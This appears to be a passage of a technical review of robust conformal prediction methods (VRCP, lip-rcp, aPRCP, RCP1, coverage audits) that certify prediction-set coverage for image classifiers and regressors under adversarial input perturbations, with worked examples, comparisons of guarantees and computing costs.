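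CROWN is an incomplete verifier: its limits always contain the exact range but may be wider. Complete verifiers find the exact range but are practical only for very small networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the complete verifier Reluplex can take several hours to verify one input to a network with 300 neurons. VRCP's proofs hold with either kind of verifier. For their image experiments, Jeary and colleagues used CROWN on TinyImageNet (200 classes) and α-CROWN, a slower and tighter variant, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

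### From output limits to prediction sets

VRCP's score is one minus the label's probability, so an upper bound on the probability gives a lower bound on the score, and a lower bound on the probability gives an upper bound on the score.

The attacked cat image from earlier has a cat probability of 0.17, so the cat label's score is 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.82, so ordinary conformal prediction leaves the label out. Suppose the verifier shows that the cat probability stays between 0.11 and 0.24 for all images within the radius. VRCP-I uses the upper limit to get a lowest possible score of 0.76. This is below the threshold, so the cat label enters the set. VRCP-I needs such a limit for every label of every test image.

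VRCP-C runs the verifier on the calibration images instead and needs a limit only for the true label. If the model gives a dog image a dog probability of 0.54 but the verifier can guarantee only 0.41, the image's calibration score rises from 0.46 to 0.59. If the 901st raised score is 0.88, that becomes the threshold, and the cat label passes with its ordinary score of 0.83.

The raised threshold is valid for only one radius, so a defender who uses VRCP-C has to recalibrate to change the radius. With VRCP-I, the defender can choose a different radius for each test input, and Jeary and colleagues recommend it for that case. They also prove that both versions return every label that ordinary conformal prediction would return for the same received input, so a loose verifier can add labels to that set but can't remove any.

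A CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that VRCP's bounds are loose. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, projected gradient descent lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal sets to 87.8%, below the 90% target. Under the same attack, coverage was 98.6% with VRCP-I and 99.5% with VRCP-C. If the calibration bounds were exact and the attack found the true worst case, VRCP-C would cover about 90%. A weak attack could explain some of the excess, but projected gradient descent is usually effective against networks without special training, so loose bounds are more likely to be the main cause.

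### Why the limits loosen with depth

CROWN introduces an error wherever a weighted sum could be either positive or negative. If the sum ranges from l to u, the gap between ReLU and the upper line is widest at zero, where it equals u|l|/(u − l). The gap is 0.75 for the range −1 to 3, and 1.5 for −2 to 6. These gaps make the computed ranges in the next layer wider than the true ones. As a result, more sums in that layer appear able to take either sign and their gaps are larger, so the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

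*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this effect for verifiers that track only the lowest and highest values. In untrained networks, tightness fell exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. CROWN is more precise, but its results also get worse with depth. Zhang and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. CROWN could rule out a successful attack within an average ℓ2 radius of 0.508 for a three-layer network and 0.228 for a four-layer one. The deeper network may also be easier to attack, which would explain some of the drop.

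Better straight lines would not solve the whole problem. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that a broad class of such verifiers could reach. Even these bounds did little to close the gap between what verifiers could certify and what attacks could achieve. However, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit by enclosing individual neurons more tightly.

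For now, VRCP suits fairly small networks. Jeary and colleagues used image classifiers with two to four convolutional layers followed by two linear layers, which reached test accuracies of 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% on TinyImageNet. Jeary and colleagues expect that for large networks, complete verifiers will be infeasible and incomplete ones will give useless bounds. Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on ImageNet, and CROWN ran out of memory on their CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million parameters.

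Training a network on attacked images usually allows tighter bounds. Jeary and colleagues did not train their networks this way because they assumed the defender does not know the radius in advance, so their results may understate how well VRCP can perform with such training.

### VRCP for regression

In regression the answer is a number, and the prediction set is an interval. Jeary and colleagues present VRCP as the first robust conformal method for this case. They build on conformalized quantile regression, in which a network predicts a low and a high quantile of the answer, here the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score measures how far the true answer y falls outside the predicted range:

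s(x, y) = max{ low(x) − y, y − high(x) }

The score is negative when y lies between low(x) and high(x). Calibration gives a threshold q as usual, and the prediction interval runs from low(x) − q to high(x) + q.

If the network's low and high predictions are 2.0 and 5.0 and q is 0.3, the ordinary interval is 1.7 to 5.3. Suppose the verifier finds that the low prediction could drop to 1.8 and the high one could rise to 5.1 within the radius. VRCP-I uses these values to return 1.5 to 5.4. VRCP-C instead computes the largest possible score of each calibration example, using the highest possible low prediction and the lowest possible high prediction. This gives a larger q, which widens every interval by the same amount.

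The experiment used three simulated games in which several agents move around a plane. In Adversary, two agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding an opponent. In Spread, three agents cooperate to stay close to three landmarks. In Push, one agent tries to keep another away from a landmark. For each game, the researchers drew 5,000 random starting positions and simulated 25 runs of five steps from each. A three-layer network predicted the quantiles of the total reward from the starting position. The researchers trained it on 1,000 of the positions and used 2,000 each for calibration and testing.

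The attacker changed the starting position by up to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm, using the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that increases the error. The target coverage was 90%. The results at 0.04 were as follows.

| Game | Ordinary: coverage | Ordinary: length | VRCP-I: coverage | VRCP-I: length | VRCP-C: coverage | VRCP-C: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
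| Adversary | 74.5% | 0.490 | 98.5% | 0.855 | 96.6% | 0.806 |
| Spread | 76.8% | 0.612 | 99.1% | 0.992 | 97.7% | 1.054 |
| Push | 84.1% | 0.652 | 96.1% | 0.800 | 92.4% | 0.795 |

Both versions kept coverage above 90% in every game and at every radius. At a radius of 0.01, VRCP-C covered between 90.5% and 91.0%, with intervals only 5% to 11% longer than the ordinary ones. The ordinary method might do worse than the table indicates, since a one-step attack is fairly weak.

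VRCP-C gave shorter intervals than VRCP-I in every combination of game and radius except Spread at 0.04, or eight of the nine. In the image experiments, VRCP-I gave the smaller sets, so neither version is tighter in general. The regression results come from very small networks, where CROWN's bounds are tightest.

### lip-rcp: a network with a built-in speed limit

A network's Lipschitz constant (the limit on output change per unit of input change) is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network made entirely of layers with constant 1 has a constant of at most 1. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant in the ℓ2 norm is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs.

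Massena and colleagues use networks designed to satisfy this limit. The software expresses each layer's weights in a form that keeps the constant at 1 throughout training. The layers are also as close to orthogonal as possible, which means they preserve distances, as a rotation does. The ImageNet network replaces ReLU with GroupSort2, an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs and so discards nothing. These choices keep the network from shrinking differences unnecessarily, so its outputs can change at close to the maximum rate and the limit of 1 is fairly tight. After training, the defender can usually export the weights as an ordinary network.

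The score also has a Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast it changes with the network's output. Write L_n for the constant of the network and L_s for that of the score. If the input moves by at most r, then

s(x, y) − L_n·L_s·r ≤ s(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y) + L_n·L_s·r.

Lip-rcp uses a score based on the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let f(x)_y be the network's raw output for label y. The score is

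s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f(x)_y − b) / T ),

where b sets the output at which the score is 0.5 and T sets how gradually the score changes around that point. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, with a slope of 1/4, and dividing by T makes the slope 1/(4T). Hence L_s = 1/(4T).

With T = 0.1, L_s is 2.5. If L_n = 1 and r = 0.03, the score can change by at most 1 × 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.075. With a threshold of 0.82, the defender would accept labels with scores up to 0.895.

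This bound assumes that the score changes at its maximum rate everywhere, but the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Massena and colleagues get a tighter bound by shifting the network's output inside the sigmoid:

1 − sigmoid( (f(x̃)_y + L_n·r − b) / T ) ≤ s(x, y)

In the example, the shift raises the number inside the sigmoid by 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. The effect on the lower bound depends on the score:

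| Score of the received image | Lower bound, subtracting 0.075 | Lower bound, shifting inside the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.426 |
| 0.82 | 0.745 | 0.771 |
| 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| 0.99 | 0.915 | 0.987 |

The two bounds nearly agree for scores in the middle of the range and differ most near 1, where unlikely labels score. At a threshold of 0.86, the looser bound would include the label with a score of 0.90, and the tighter one would exclude it. The tighter bound requires no extra computation.

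A similar bound exists for ordinary softmax probabilities, which depend on the outputs for all labels. In the worst case, the output for the label being scored rises by L_n·r and all the others fall by the same amount. The gap between that output and any other can then change by 2·L_n·r, whereas the sigmoid score depends on only one output, which can change by at most L_n·r.

### Why calibration and inference give the same sets

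VRCP needs separate calibration and inference versions because its bounds differ from one input to the next. Lip-rcp uses the same constant M = L_n·L_s·r for all inputs, so applying the bound at calibration or at inference gives the same prediction set, which contains every label y with s(x̃, y) ≤ q + M.

Massena and colleagues make this argument but define the robust calibration threshold with the lower bounds on the scores. The threshold has to use the upper bounds, because lower bounds would give q − M and make the prediction sets smaller, when robustness requires larger ones.

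Applying the tighter bound at calibration is also equivalent to applying it at inference, even though the shift in the score now varies, because the raw output always shifts by L_n·r and the sigmoid preserves the ranking of outputs. If the threshold corresponds to a raw output of c, the ordinary set contains every label with an output of at least c, and the robust set lowers that cutoff to c − L_n·r. In this form T and b cancel out. RSCP's constant shift works in much the same way, but it relies on averaging over noise instead of lip-rcp's restricted weights.

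### Why an ordinary network will not do

The bound holds for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, but computing the exact constant for an existing classifier is NP-hard in general. The usual substitute is the product of the spectral norms of all layers, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives from the rule that the Lipschitz constants of composed layers multiply. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks but warns that it can be "overly conservative".

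The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same difference as much as it can. Suppose one layer multiplies its first number by 3 and its second by 1/3, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. ReLU makes the bound looser still, because it often sets a difference to zero where the product counts it in full.

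The bound loosens quickly with depth. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 each give a product of 1,024. With T = 0.1 and r = 0.03, the bound on the change in the score would be 76.8. The score only ranges from 0 to 1, so every set would contain every label. Dividing the outputs by 1,024 would reduce the constant to 1, but it would also shrink the differences between labels by the same factor, so the sets would be just as uninformative.

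More careful estimates are still too loose. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lip, which bounds the Lipschitz constant only near each image. Fast-Lip certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.004, and CROWN certified 0.075, about 18 times as much. A certificate needs an upper limit on the true constant, and measuring how fast the outputs change on real data gives only a lower limit, as *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Massena and colleagues therefore test only networks that meet the constraint by design, though they expect better estimation methods to make lip-rcp usable with other models.

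### Certification without sampling

VRCP and lip-rcp compute their bounds directly from the network's weights, so the bounds have no sampling error. The methods do not need Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson margins, or to set aside part of α for the chance that a bound fails. The same image always gives the same bounds, and the defender does not need fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict.

In exchange, the defender has less freedom in choosing the network. A smoothing bound is valid for any classifier, including one that the defender can only query, although the sets are large if the classifier performs poorly on noisy inputs. VRCP needs access to the weights and a verifier that can handle every type of layer in the network. An existing network may meet these requirements, but if it is deep, the sets, though valid, may be too large to be useful.

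Lip-rcp has the strictest requirement, since its guarantee fails if the network's true Lipschitz constant exceeds the assumed one. The defender usually has to train a new network for it. Massena and colleagues note that most deep networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but that attention-based architectures, such as transformers, are an exception. A defender with a pretrained transformer can apply smoothing to it, but would have to replace the model to use lip-rcp.

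## What aPRCP, RCP1 and coverage audits guarantee

RSCP+, CAS, BinCP, VRCP and lip-rcp all bound individual scores, although the user only asked for coverage, which is an average over many inputs. A defender can also work with that average directly, which usually takes less computation. However, the resulting guarantees differ in strength, and one of them does not apply to deliberate attackers.

### aPRCP: coverage under random perturbations

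Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the attacker with a random process. They assume that the perturbation ε comes from a known distribution over perturbations of length at most r, and that it does not depend on the input or its label. Their goal is

P[ Y ∈ C(X + ε) ] ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability includes the random draw of ε. Robust coverage requires the set to keep the true label under the worst ε, whereas this definition only requires it to do so under most of them.

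aPRCP (adaptive probabilistically robust conformal prediction) takes a quantile of quantiles. The user chooses α and a number s between 0 and α. The steps below use α = 0.1, s = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples.

1. The defender draws 128 random perturbations of each calibration input and scores the true label on every perturbed copy.
2. For each example, the defender keeps the score at level (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) = 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%. This is the 123rd of the 128 scores in ascending order.
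3. The defender sorts the 1,000 kept scores and takes the one at level 1 − α + s = 95%, which has rank 951, as the threshold.
4. At inference, the defender scores the received input once and returns every label that passes.

The proof multiplies the two levels. For at least 95% of inputs, the score from step 2 would be at or below the threshold. For each of these inputs, at least 94.7% of the perturbations leave the true label in the set, so overall coverage is at least 0.95 × 0.947, or about 0.9.

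The proof uses exact quantiles, but the program estimates them from samples. Ghosh and colleagues show separately that the estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, but they do not widen the threshold to allow for it. The 90% coverage is therefore approximate even for the assumed noise.

A simpler procedure would meet the definition exactly. If the defender adds one draw of the assumed noise to each calibration input and then calibrates as usual, the noisy calibration examples and the noisy test example are exchangeable, so coverage is at least 90% without s or the 128 copies. Unlike this procedure, aPRCP gives some control over how failures spread across inputs, because it aims to keep the true label in the prediction set under 94.7% of perturbations for 95% of inputs, rather than only under 90% of perturbations overall.

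### Why aPRCP certifies nothing against an attacker

An attacker chooses the perturbation after looking at the image and the model, so the perturbation depends on the input. The theorem does not cover this case, even if the perturbation is shorter than r.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that s = 0 recovers the worst case, since the level in step 2 is then 100%. This is true of the exact quantile but not of the program, which uses only 128 random draws. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the score rises fastest. A random perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.125 typically moves the image about 0.002 in that direction, and the best of 128 draws moves it about 0.006. An attacker who follows the gradient moves it the full 0.125, about 20 times as far.

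A second theorem allows for some error in the assumed distribution. Suppose the probability of any set of perturbations differs by at most d between calibration and test time. The defender can then restore the guarantee by raising the level in step 2 by d. That level cannot exceed 100%, so d can be at most 0.053 in the example and can never exceed α, whatever the choice of s. A deliberate attack produces one particular perturbation for each image, to which the assumed distribution gives practically no probability, so d is close to 1.

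One experiment also falls outside this theorem. Ghosh and colleagues drew perturbation lengths uniformly between 0 and 0.125 at calibration and between 0 and 1 at test time, and report that setting d = 0.1 was enough to reach the target. Seven eighths of the test perturbations were longer than any at calibration, so the true d was at least 0.875. The result suggests that these networks tolerate random noise well.

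They also tested aPRCP under attack, with classifiers trained on noisy images, and found coverage within two percentage points of the 90% target. RSCP covered more than 95%, with larger sets. But the attack on aPRCP was a version of projected gradient descent designed for smoothed classifiers, although aPRCP does not smooth its scores. They used the standard version only against ordinary conformal prediction, whose coverage fell below 80%. A standard attack on aPRCP might have lowered its coverage further.

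The guarantee suits perturbations that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, if the defender can sample from their distribution.

### Calibrating on attacked data

Random perturbations are a poor substitute for an attack, so a defender might attack the calibration examples instead. Qian and Xing (2025) analyse this approach in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. They perturb every calibration input with an attack of a chosen strength and then calibrate as usual. Their experiments use the one-step fast gradient sign method.

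If the test attacker uses the same algorithm and strength as the calibration attack, the perturbed examples are exchangeable, as in the proof for VRCP-C, and coverage reaches its target. But VRCP-C calibrates on proven upper bounds, whereas an attack may not find the highest possible score. The threshold may therefore be too low for an attacker with a better algorithm.

Because the defender doesn't know the strength of the test attack, Qian and Xing settle for a tolerance band, such as 87% to 93% around a target of 90%. They show that coverage stays in the band for a range of test strengths. The length of this range is

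β / (G · g),

where β is the permitted deviation (0.03 here), G is the rate at which the model's probability for the label changes with the input, and g is the density of the calibration scores near the threshold. If G were 2 and g were 0.5, the range would be 0.03 long. A stronger attack at calibration moves the range towards stronger test attacks but does not lengthen it. A defender who prepares for strong attacks may thus get more than 93% coverage on clean inputs, and correspondingly larger sets.

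The formula is an approximation for small perturbations, and the defender would have to estimate G and g. Qian and Xing derive it for ℓ2 attacks, test it with ℓ∞ attacks, and argue that the guarantees do not depend on the attack or the norm. This is right as long as the calibration attack matches the test attack, but it doesn't help against an attacker who switches to a different one.

### RCP1: one noisy copy and a higher calibration level

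RCP1 also calibrates on noisy data, but the defender adds the noise, and the attacker can still choose the worst perturbation within r. The procedure in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* has three steps.

1. The defender adds one draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each calibration input and scores the true label on this noisy copy.
2. The defender takes the threshold at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α′)⌉, where the raised level is 1 − α′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ ).
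3. At inference, the defender adds a fresh draw of noise to the received input and returns every label whose score on this single copy is at most the threshold.

For α = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282 and r/σ is 0.5, so the raised level is Φ(1.782) = 96.3%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the threshold moves from rank 901 to rank 964.

To see why this is enough, take one test image and hold the threshold fixed. Let β be the probability, over the test noise alone, that the set for the clean image contains the true label. Like BinCP's share of passing copies, β is the average of a yes-or-no answer over all noisy copies. The smoothing bound therefore applies to it, and an attacker can lower it at most to

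c(β) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ ).

β differs between images, and calibration only ensures that its average is at least 0.963. If every image had β = 0.963, the attacker could lower each one to 0.90 at worst, and the proof would be complete. The remaining step is to show that an uneven spread of β cannot be worse than an even one.

This follows because c is convex (its graph curves upwards), so the average of c(β) is never below c of the average β. For example, if r/σ = 0.5 and β is 1 for half the images and 0.8 for the other half, the attacker cannot affect the images at 1 but can lower the others to 0.634, which gives average coverage of 81.7%. If all images had β = 0.9, the attacker could lower average coverage to 78.3%. An even spread is therefore the worst case for a given average, and the raised level is chosen for that case. If the graph of c curved downwards, an uneven spread could be worse,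 and knowing the average would not be enough.

The curve bends upward because of the worst-case function behind the smoothing bound. For a small β, that function equals 1 only on the noisy copies that the attacker's shift makes rarest. As β grows, it must also equal 1 on copies that the shift makes less rare or even more common, so each additional point of β preserves more coverage than the previous one. The proof of convexity does not require Gaussian noise.

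RCP1 never estimates β or any other average over noise, so it needs no Monte Carlo correction. The argument also doesn't depend on the output being a set of labels, so it works unchanged for regression and extends to losses other than a missing label. In an experiment with street scenes, the task was to mark every pixel that might belong to a car, and the mask was allowed to miss 15% of the car's pixels on average. With r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, the defender has to calibrate for a loss of Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.15) − 0.24 ), or about 10%, instead of 15%. The average mask grew from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image in a single run with 100 calibration images.

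### How much calibration data RCP1 needs

The raised level approaches 100% quickly as the radius grows. If the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α′)⌉ exceeds n, no calibration score has that rank, and the defender must return every label. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α′ − 1. The table gives the smallest sufficient n for several settings with σ = 0.5, next to the average set size that *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reports for CIFAR-10.

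| Target coverage | Radius r | Raised level | Smallest sufficient n | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 98.9% | 88 | 5.32 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 99.4% | 178 | 6.28 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 244 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 99.7% | 369 | 10 |

The researchers calibrated on 10% of 2,048 images, or about 205. The prediction sets are informative in the three rows that need fewer examples than this, and they contain all ten labels in the two rows that need more. The trivial sets at r = 0.75 and a 90% target therefore result from too little calibration data. The size of the calibration set clearly affects performance at these radii, although the paper's appendix states that it does not affect the final performance.

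With 369 or more examples, the threshold would be an actual score, but the sets might still be large because the threshold would lie at the 99.7th percentile, among the scores of the images on which the model does worst. More noise would reduce the number of examples required (to 47 at σ = 1) but make the classifier less accurate.

Too few calibration examples may not explain every trivial set. On ImageNet, RCP1 returned all 1,000 labels at r = 1. If σ was 0.5 there too, avoiding a trivial set at this radius requires about 1,940 calibration examples, and 10% of the 50,000 images the paper mentions for this model would be 5,000. In that case, either the experiment used fewer images or the highest scores were so close to 1 that almost any label passed.

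BinCP avoids this problem because its calibration level stays close to 1 − α at every radius, but it needs many noisy copies of each input. RCP1 in effect replaces those copies with labelled examples, which suits a defender with plenty of labelled data and a slow model.

### Fresh noise and random sets

RCP1's guarantee averages over the test noise, so the attacker must not be able to predict that noise. If the defender reused one fixed noise pattern and the attacker knew it, the attacker could run an ordinary gradient attack on the network with the pattern already added, and the averaging would no longer protect the label. The guarantee still holds if the attacker knows the calibration data, the noise added to it and the threshold, because the smoothing bound holds with all of these fixed.

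The guarantee applies to each query separately, so drawing fresh noise for every query also has a drawback when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the prediction set for an attacked image contains the true label in 90% of noise draws, someone who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one set without that label.

The same randomness affects honest users. The set for an image depends on a single draw of noise, so two runs can return different sets. On CIFAR-10, RCP1's set sizes varied considerably more between draws than BinCP's did with 150 copies. This variation doesn't change average coverage, but it matters if someone has to justify a decision about a particular image.

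VRCP-I gives a stronger guarantee for individual inputs than RCP1 does, because its robust set always contains the ordinary set for the clean image. RCP1 only ensures that prediction sets for attacked images contain the true label often enough on average.

### Proxy certificates for single predictions

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies the idea behind RCP1 to classifiers that return a single label. Conventional methods certify such a classifier's prediction only if no perturbation within r can change it. Randomized smoothing can do this for any model, but it may take about 2,000 noisy copies per image. The paper instead uses a proxy that takes little compute, which could be as simple as accepting a prediction when the model's top probability exceeds a cut-off λ.

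The proxy will sometimes approve a prediction that an attack has changed. To limit these false approvals, the defender calibrates λ on unlabelled examples with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from the rate of missing the true label to other losses. As in RCP1, the defender sets a stricter target to allow for the attack. For a permitted false-approval rate of 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the variant with one noisy copy per calibration example uses a target of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%, on the calibration data.

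In an ImageNet experiment with these settings, randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, using 2,000 passes through the network per image. The proxy approved 56.11%, using one pass for the certificate and 50 to determine the predicted label. Running the proxy first, and the full certificate only on images that the proxy rejected, approved 72.35% with an average of 829 passes per image. The additional 2.29% of images are those that the proxy approved but the full certificate would have rejected.

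The 5% limit applies to all inputs, including those that the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, false approvals could make up almost 9% of the approved predictions without violating the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the false approval rate can exceed 5% for a particular calibration set or class, and they assume fresh noise for every query. Proxy certificates have the same kind of guarantee as RCP1, but they cannot replace a robust conformal method because they don't produce prediction sets.

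### Coverage audits

An audit leaves the ordinary prediction sets unchanged and calculates how far an attack could lower their coverage. This suits a user who wants small sets and can accept, say, 80% coverage during an attack. For a given radius, Massena and colleagues use m further labelled examples, independent of the calibration set, as follows.

1. For each audit example, the defender computes a proven upper bound on the score of its true label over all inputs within r, using a Lipschitz constant or a verifier.
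2. The defender counts the examples whose upper bound is still at most the ordinary threshold q. No attack within r can remove the true label from these sets.
3. The defender turns this share into a lower confidence limit on coverage under attack, using the same exact binomial limit that BinCP applies to noisy copies.

Suppose 4,200 of 5,000 audit examples, or 84%, pass at r = 0.03. With the total error probability the researchers allowed, δ = 0.0001, the certified coverage is about 81%. A matching calculation with lower bounds on the scores gives an upper bound on coverage.

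Their Theorem 3.3 makes these limits valid for all radii at once, so the user can look at the whole curve before deciding which attacks to worry about. Because worst-case coverage can only fall as the radius grows, it is enough to control the error at m − 1 radii, spaced so that coverage falls by at most 1/m between neighbours. The theorem does this by dividing δ by 2(m − 1). If the defender had audited only one radius in the example, the certified coverage would have been about 82%, roughly one percentage point higher than with the whole curve.

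The appendix proves the theorem's limits only with an additional margin of 1/m, which the theorem omits. With m = 5,000 examples, this margin is 0.02 percentage points and makes no practical difference.

An audit can also reveal an unlucky calibration set, because it tests the threshold the defender actually uses instead of averaging over possible thresholds. But it requires independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable ones.

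The quality of an audit depends on the score bounds. On CIFAR-10, the bounds from Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic coverage limits than those from CROWN. But CROWN needs a small network, so the two kinds of bounds were computed on different networks, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bounds from that of the networks. On the larger data sets, Massena and colleagues could audit only the Lipschitz networks.

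Massena and colleagues found an error in a lower bound that Gendler and colleagues had published on the coverage of unadjusted sets under attack. The bound is computed from the calibration data, so it varies between calibration sets, but the coverage probability it is meant to bound is a fixed average over all of them. A favourable calibration set can therefore yield a bound above the true coverage. The error arises because the proof uses a lemma that holds only for a level fixed in advance. According to Massena and colleagues, the CAS paper makes the same mistake.

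The problem resembles overfitting, because the same examples are used to set the threshold and then to test it. Theorem 3.3 therefore requires separate audit data. The error does not affect the theorem for RSCP's adjusted sets.

### What "certified" means for each method

The guarantees differ in which attackers they cover and in what they average over. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

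| Rank | Method | Attacker | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VRCP, lip-rcp | any attack within r | For at least 1 − α of inputs, the label stays in the set under every permitted perturbation. |
| 2 | RSCP+, CAS, BinCP | any attack within r that cannot predict the test noise | The set contains the label with probability at least 1 − α, which already allows for errors in the estimated bounds. |
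| 3 | RCP1 | as for rank 2 | Coverage is at least 1 − α on average over the noise, but an input may lose its label on some draws. |
| 4 | Coverage audits | any attack within r | Coverage stays above a calculated level, usually below 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ. |
| 5 | RSCP | as for rank 2 | Coverage is at least 1 − α only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. |
| 6 | Calibration on attacked data | the attack used at calibration | Coverage is at least 1 − α if the attacks match and approximately right for similar strengths. |
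| 7 | aPRCP | none, only random noise from a known distribution | Coverage is about 1 − α on average over that noise. |

Whether coverage audits rank above RCP1 is debatable. They are stricter about individual inputs, because they count only labels that no permitted attack can remove, but they do not let the user choose the coverage. A user who cares more about knowing the true coverage than about reaching 90% could reasonably rank them higher.

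Massena and colleagues classify VRCP, lip-rcp, RSCP+ and CAS as certifiable, and RSCP and aPRCP as not certifiable. Their comparison omits BinCP and RCP1, but both would qualify because their proofs cover the worst case and the procedure as run, even though RCP1's guarantee for each input is weaker. Sampling more noisy copies brings RSCP arbitrarily close to its guarantee, but no amount of sampling makes aPRCP's guarantee apply to an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

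## Computing cost at calibration and at inference

Methods with similar guarantees can differ about a thousandfold in the number of model runs they need. Ordinary split conformal prediction runs the model once for each calibration example and once for each test input, because one run gives the scores of all labels. Sorting the scores and comparing them with the threshold take almost no time. Most smoothing methods multiply the number of model runs, VRCP replaces some model runs with verifier runs, and lip-rcp and RCP1 leave the number unchanged.

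### Cost per score

Massena and colleagues list the time needed to compute one score for RSCP, CAS, lip-rcp and both versions of VRCP. The table below restates their list and adds the other methods. In it, t_f is the time for one model run, t_v for one verifier run, and t_b for one CAS bound. The last column counts the runs for the set-up Massena and colleagues used to time the methods on CIFAR-10, with 4,750 calibration images, 4,750 test images and 1,024 noisy copies. The counts use 150 copies for BinCP and 128 for aPRCP.

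| Method | Per calibration example | Per test input | Total for the CIFAR-10 set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | t_f | t_f | 9,500 model runs |
| RSCP, RSCP+ | n_mc × t_f | n_mc × t_f | 9.7 million model runs |
| CAS | n_mc × t_f + t_b | n_mc × t_f | 9.7 million model runs, 4,750 bounds |
| BinCP | n_mc × t_f | n_mc × t_f | 1.4 million model runs, 1 bound |
| RCP1 | t_f | t_f | 9,500 model runs, 1 bound |
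| aPRCP | 128 × t_f | t_f | 0.6 million model runs |
| VRCP-I | t_f | t_v | 4,750 model runs, 4,750 verifier runs |
| VRCP-C | t_v | t_f | 4,750 model runs, 4,750 verifier runs |
| lip-rcp | t_f | t_f | 9,500 model runs |

The CAS row differs from the published one, which gives n_mc at calibration and n_mc × t_b at inference. CAS computes each bound from the whole distribution of noisy copies, not one bound per copy, so n_mc and t_b should be added rather than multiplied. CAS can also compute the bounds at calibration, where it needs only one per example, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* points out. Bounding the test scores instead takes t_b for every label of every input.

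BinCP probably saves more running time by using fewer copies than by needing only one bound, since *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* describes the time for certificates as negligible compared with the time for model runs.

### Why verifier runs can move and noisy copies cannot

VRCP starts from an ordinary score, which takes one model run to compute. It needs the verifier's bound on only one side of the comparison between score and threshold, so the other side can use ordinary scores.

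In RSCP, CAS and BinCP, the score is an average over noisy copies of an image. The ranking argument requires the same kind of score for calibration and test examples, so both need the copies. If a defender calibrated on plain scores and smoothed only the test images, the threshold would be too low, because noise makes images harder to classify. For example, a cat image with a plain score of 0.10 might have a smoothed score of 0.30. Coverage would then fall short even without an attack. Smoothing only the calibration images would also fail, because nothing limits how far an attacker can move a plain test score.

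A smoothing method can move only its bound computation from inference to calibration. For example, CAS (lite), a version of CAS in the timing experiment by Massena and colleagues, uses the CAS bounds only at calibration but still needs 1,024 model runs for each test image.

Calibration and inference can use different numbers of copies, although the published BinCP algorithms use the same number for both. In CAS and BinCP, the confidence limits for the calibration examples and for the test image hold separately, so the proofs would also allow, say, 2,000 copies of each calibration image and 150 of each test image. This would tighten the threshold without slowing inference.

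RCP1 escapes the double cost because its score comes from a single noisy copy.

### Choosing between VRCP-C and VRCP-I

VRCP-C runs the verifier once for each calibration example, and VRCP-I runs it once for each test input. If every run takes the same compute, then with 4,750 calibration examples, VRCP-C uses less compute than VRCP-I once there are more than about 4,750 test inputs. For 100,000 test inputs, VRCP-I needs about 21 times as many runs as VRCP-C.

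The runs may not take the same amount of computation, because Jeary and colleagues bound every label in VRCP-I but only the true one in VRCP-C. If the verifier handled each label separately, VRCP-I would need ten times as much computation per image on CIFAR-10, and VRCP-C would need less in total from 475 test images onwards. But verifiers often bound all outputs together, and the labels share the computation in the hidden layers. The break-even point therefore lies between 475 and 4,750 test images, probably nearer the upper end.

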